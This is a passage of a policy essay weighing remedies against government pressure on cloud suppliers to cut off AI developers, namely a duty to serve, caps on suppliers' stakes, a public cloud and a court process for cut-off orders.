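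The word "lawful" leaves a large gap, since a government could end the duty by declaring the developer's conduct unlawful. The duty also wouldn't create more chips, so if every machine is busy, the law would have to specify whether a developer with an expiring contract comes before a new customer. Ramzanali would also prohibit discounts for committed spending, though long commitments help developers reserve capacity and suppliers finance it. Safety advocates object that a provider that believes a customer is training something dangerous might keep serving it for fear of a fine, unless the statute included a clear exception.

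### Limits on suppliers' stakes

In 1906, Congress stopped railroads from hauling goods they had produced themselves, largely to prevent them from favoring their own coal. Ramzanali's draft bill would similarly separate cloud infrastructure from AI. It would prohibit a cloud provider from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops AI models, and would give companies 12 months to comply. Control would include holding 25% of the stock, and Amazon would stay just below that with 23.6% of Anthropic. But the draft also counts access to competitively sensitive information as a beneficial interest, and that might cover what Amazon learns from selling Claude.

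Separation would remove the supplier's incentive to hurt a rival, but also its largest reason to defend the developer. Without its shares, Amazon's loss in the middle case falls from $85 billion to $27 billion, so the threat of a $150 billion punishment works if Amazon thinks the punishment is more than 18% likely, compared with 57% before. Someone whose main worry is unfair competition may accept that, even though it helps the state pressure the developer through Amazon.

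The bill would also force some AI developers that own their compute to rent it instead. Google sells cloud services, so it would have to separate its cloud business from DeepMind, which would then need a compute supplier. Meta could keep both its models and its data centers, because the bill exempts private data centers and Meta does not run a public cloud.

A smaller step would be to cap stakes in developers. Anthropic's agreements already do this, at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon still held 14.6% at the share sale, so a cap's effect evidently depends on which shares it counts and when. A statutory cap would also make it harder for developers to raise money, since Amazon and Google had put roughly $51 billion into Anthropic by the time of the sale.

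### Public compute

A government could build its own data centers and rent them to developers, who would then depend less on their rivals. Ramzanali mentions a proposal to use the Defense Production Act to create a public cloud.

Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. A public cloud that could supply one developer of that size would cost about as much. A smaller public cloud could help universities and startups but could not meet the needs of a frontier developer that had lost its main supplier.

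The more basic objection to a public cloud is that an official who wanted a developer cut off would no longer need to persuade anyone. But the Constitution binds a public cloud, unlike Amazon, so a developer that lost public compute over its opinions could sue the supplier directly under the First Amendment, without having to prove that an official coerced a private company. The Washington appeals court's ruling against Anthropic suggests that this right may be weak once officials invoke national security. An independent board, or several states sharing ownership, would make political cut-offs harder.

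Ramzanali also recommends designating cloud computing as critical infrastructure. One advantage he lists is that the government could then use the Defense Production Act to allocate cloud capacity for defense. This would be a new danger for a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon.

### A legal process for cut-offs

The remaining remedy would regulate the government's demands on suppliers. A statute could forbid officials to ask a supplier to cut off a developer except through a written order that names the legal ground, goes to both companies, and comes before a judge within days. Officials would have to record any other contact with the supplier about the developer. Such records would have helped the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, who could not connect particular officials to particular removals of content.

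Emergencies don't allow time for a hearing. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, though it normally expires after 14 days. A similar order could stop a dangerous training run while both sides prepared their evidence. It would be less suitable for a model serving hundreds of millions of people, because even a short shutdown would do a lot of harm.

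A formal process might make cut-offs more common, because a lawful order gives a supplier a defense against a claim for breach of contract and an excuse to offer other customers. Officials could also bypass the process by continuing to phone suppliers, which leaves no record, or by waiting for a supplier to find a reason in its own terms of service. A narrow duty to serve would help with this informal pressure. If a supplier had to give existing customers several months' notice unless a court ordered otherwise, a quiet request from an official could not produce an immediate shutdown.

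Of these remedies, a court process combined with a notice period does the most to protect developers while still letting the government act against a dangerous model. It would do little about slow deliveries, worse prices or a missed contract renewal, which a supplier can explain in many ways. Congress would also have to pass it, probably with the support of a president whose officials it would restrain.
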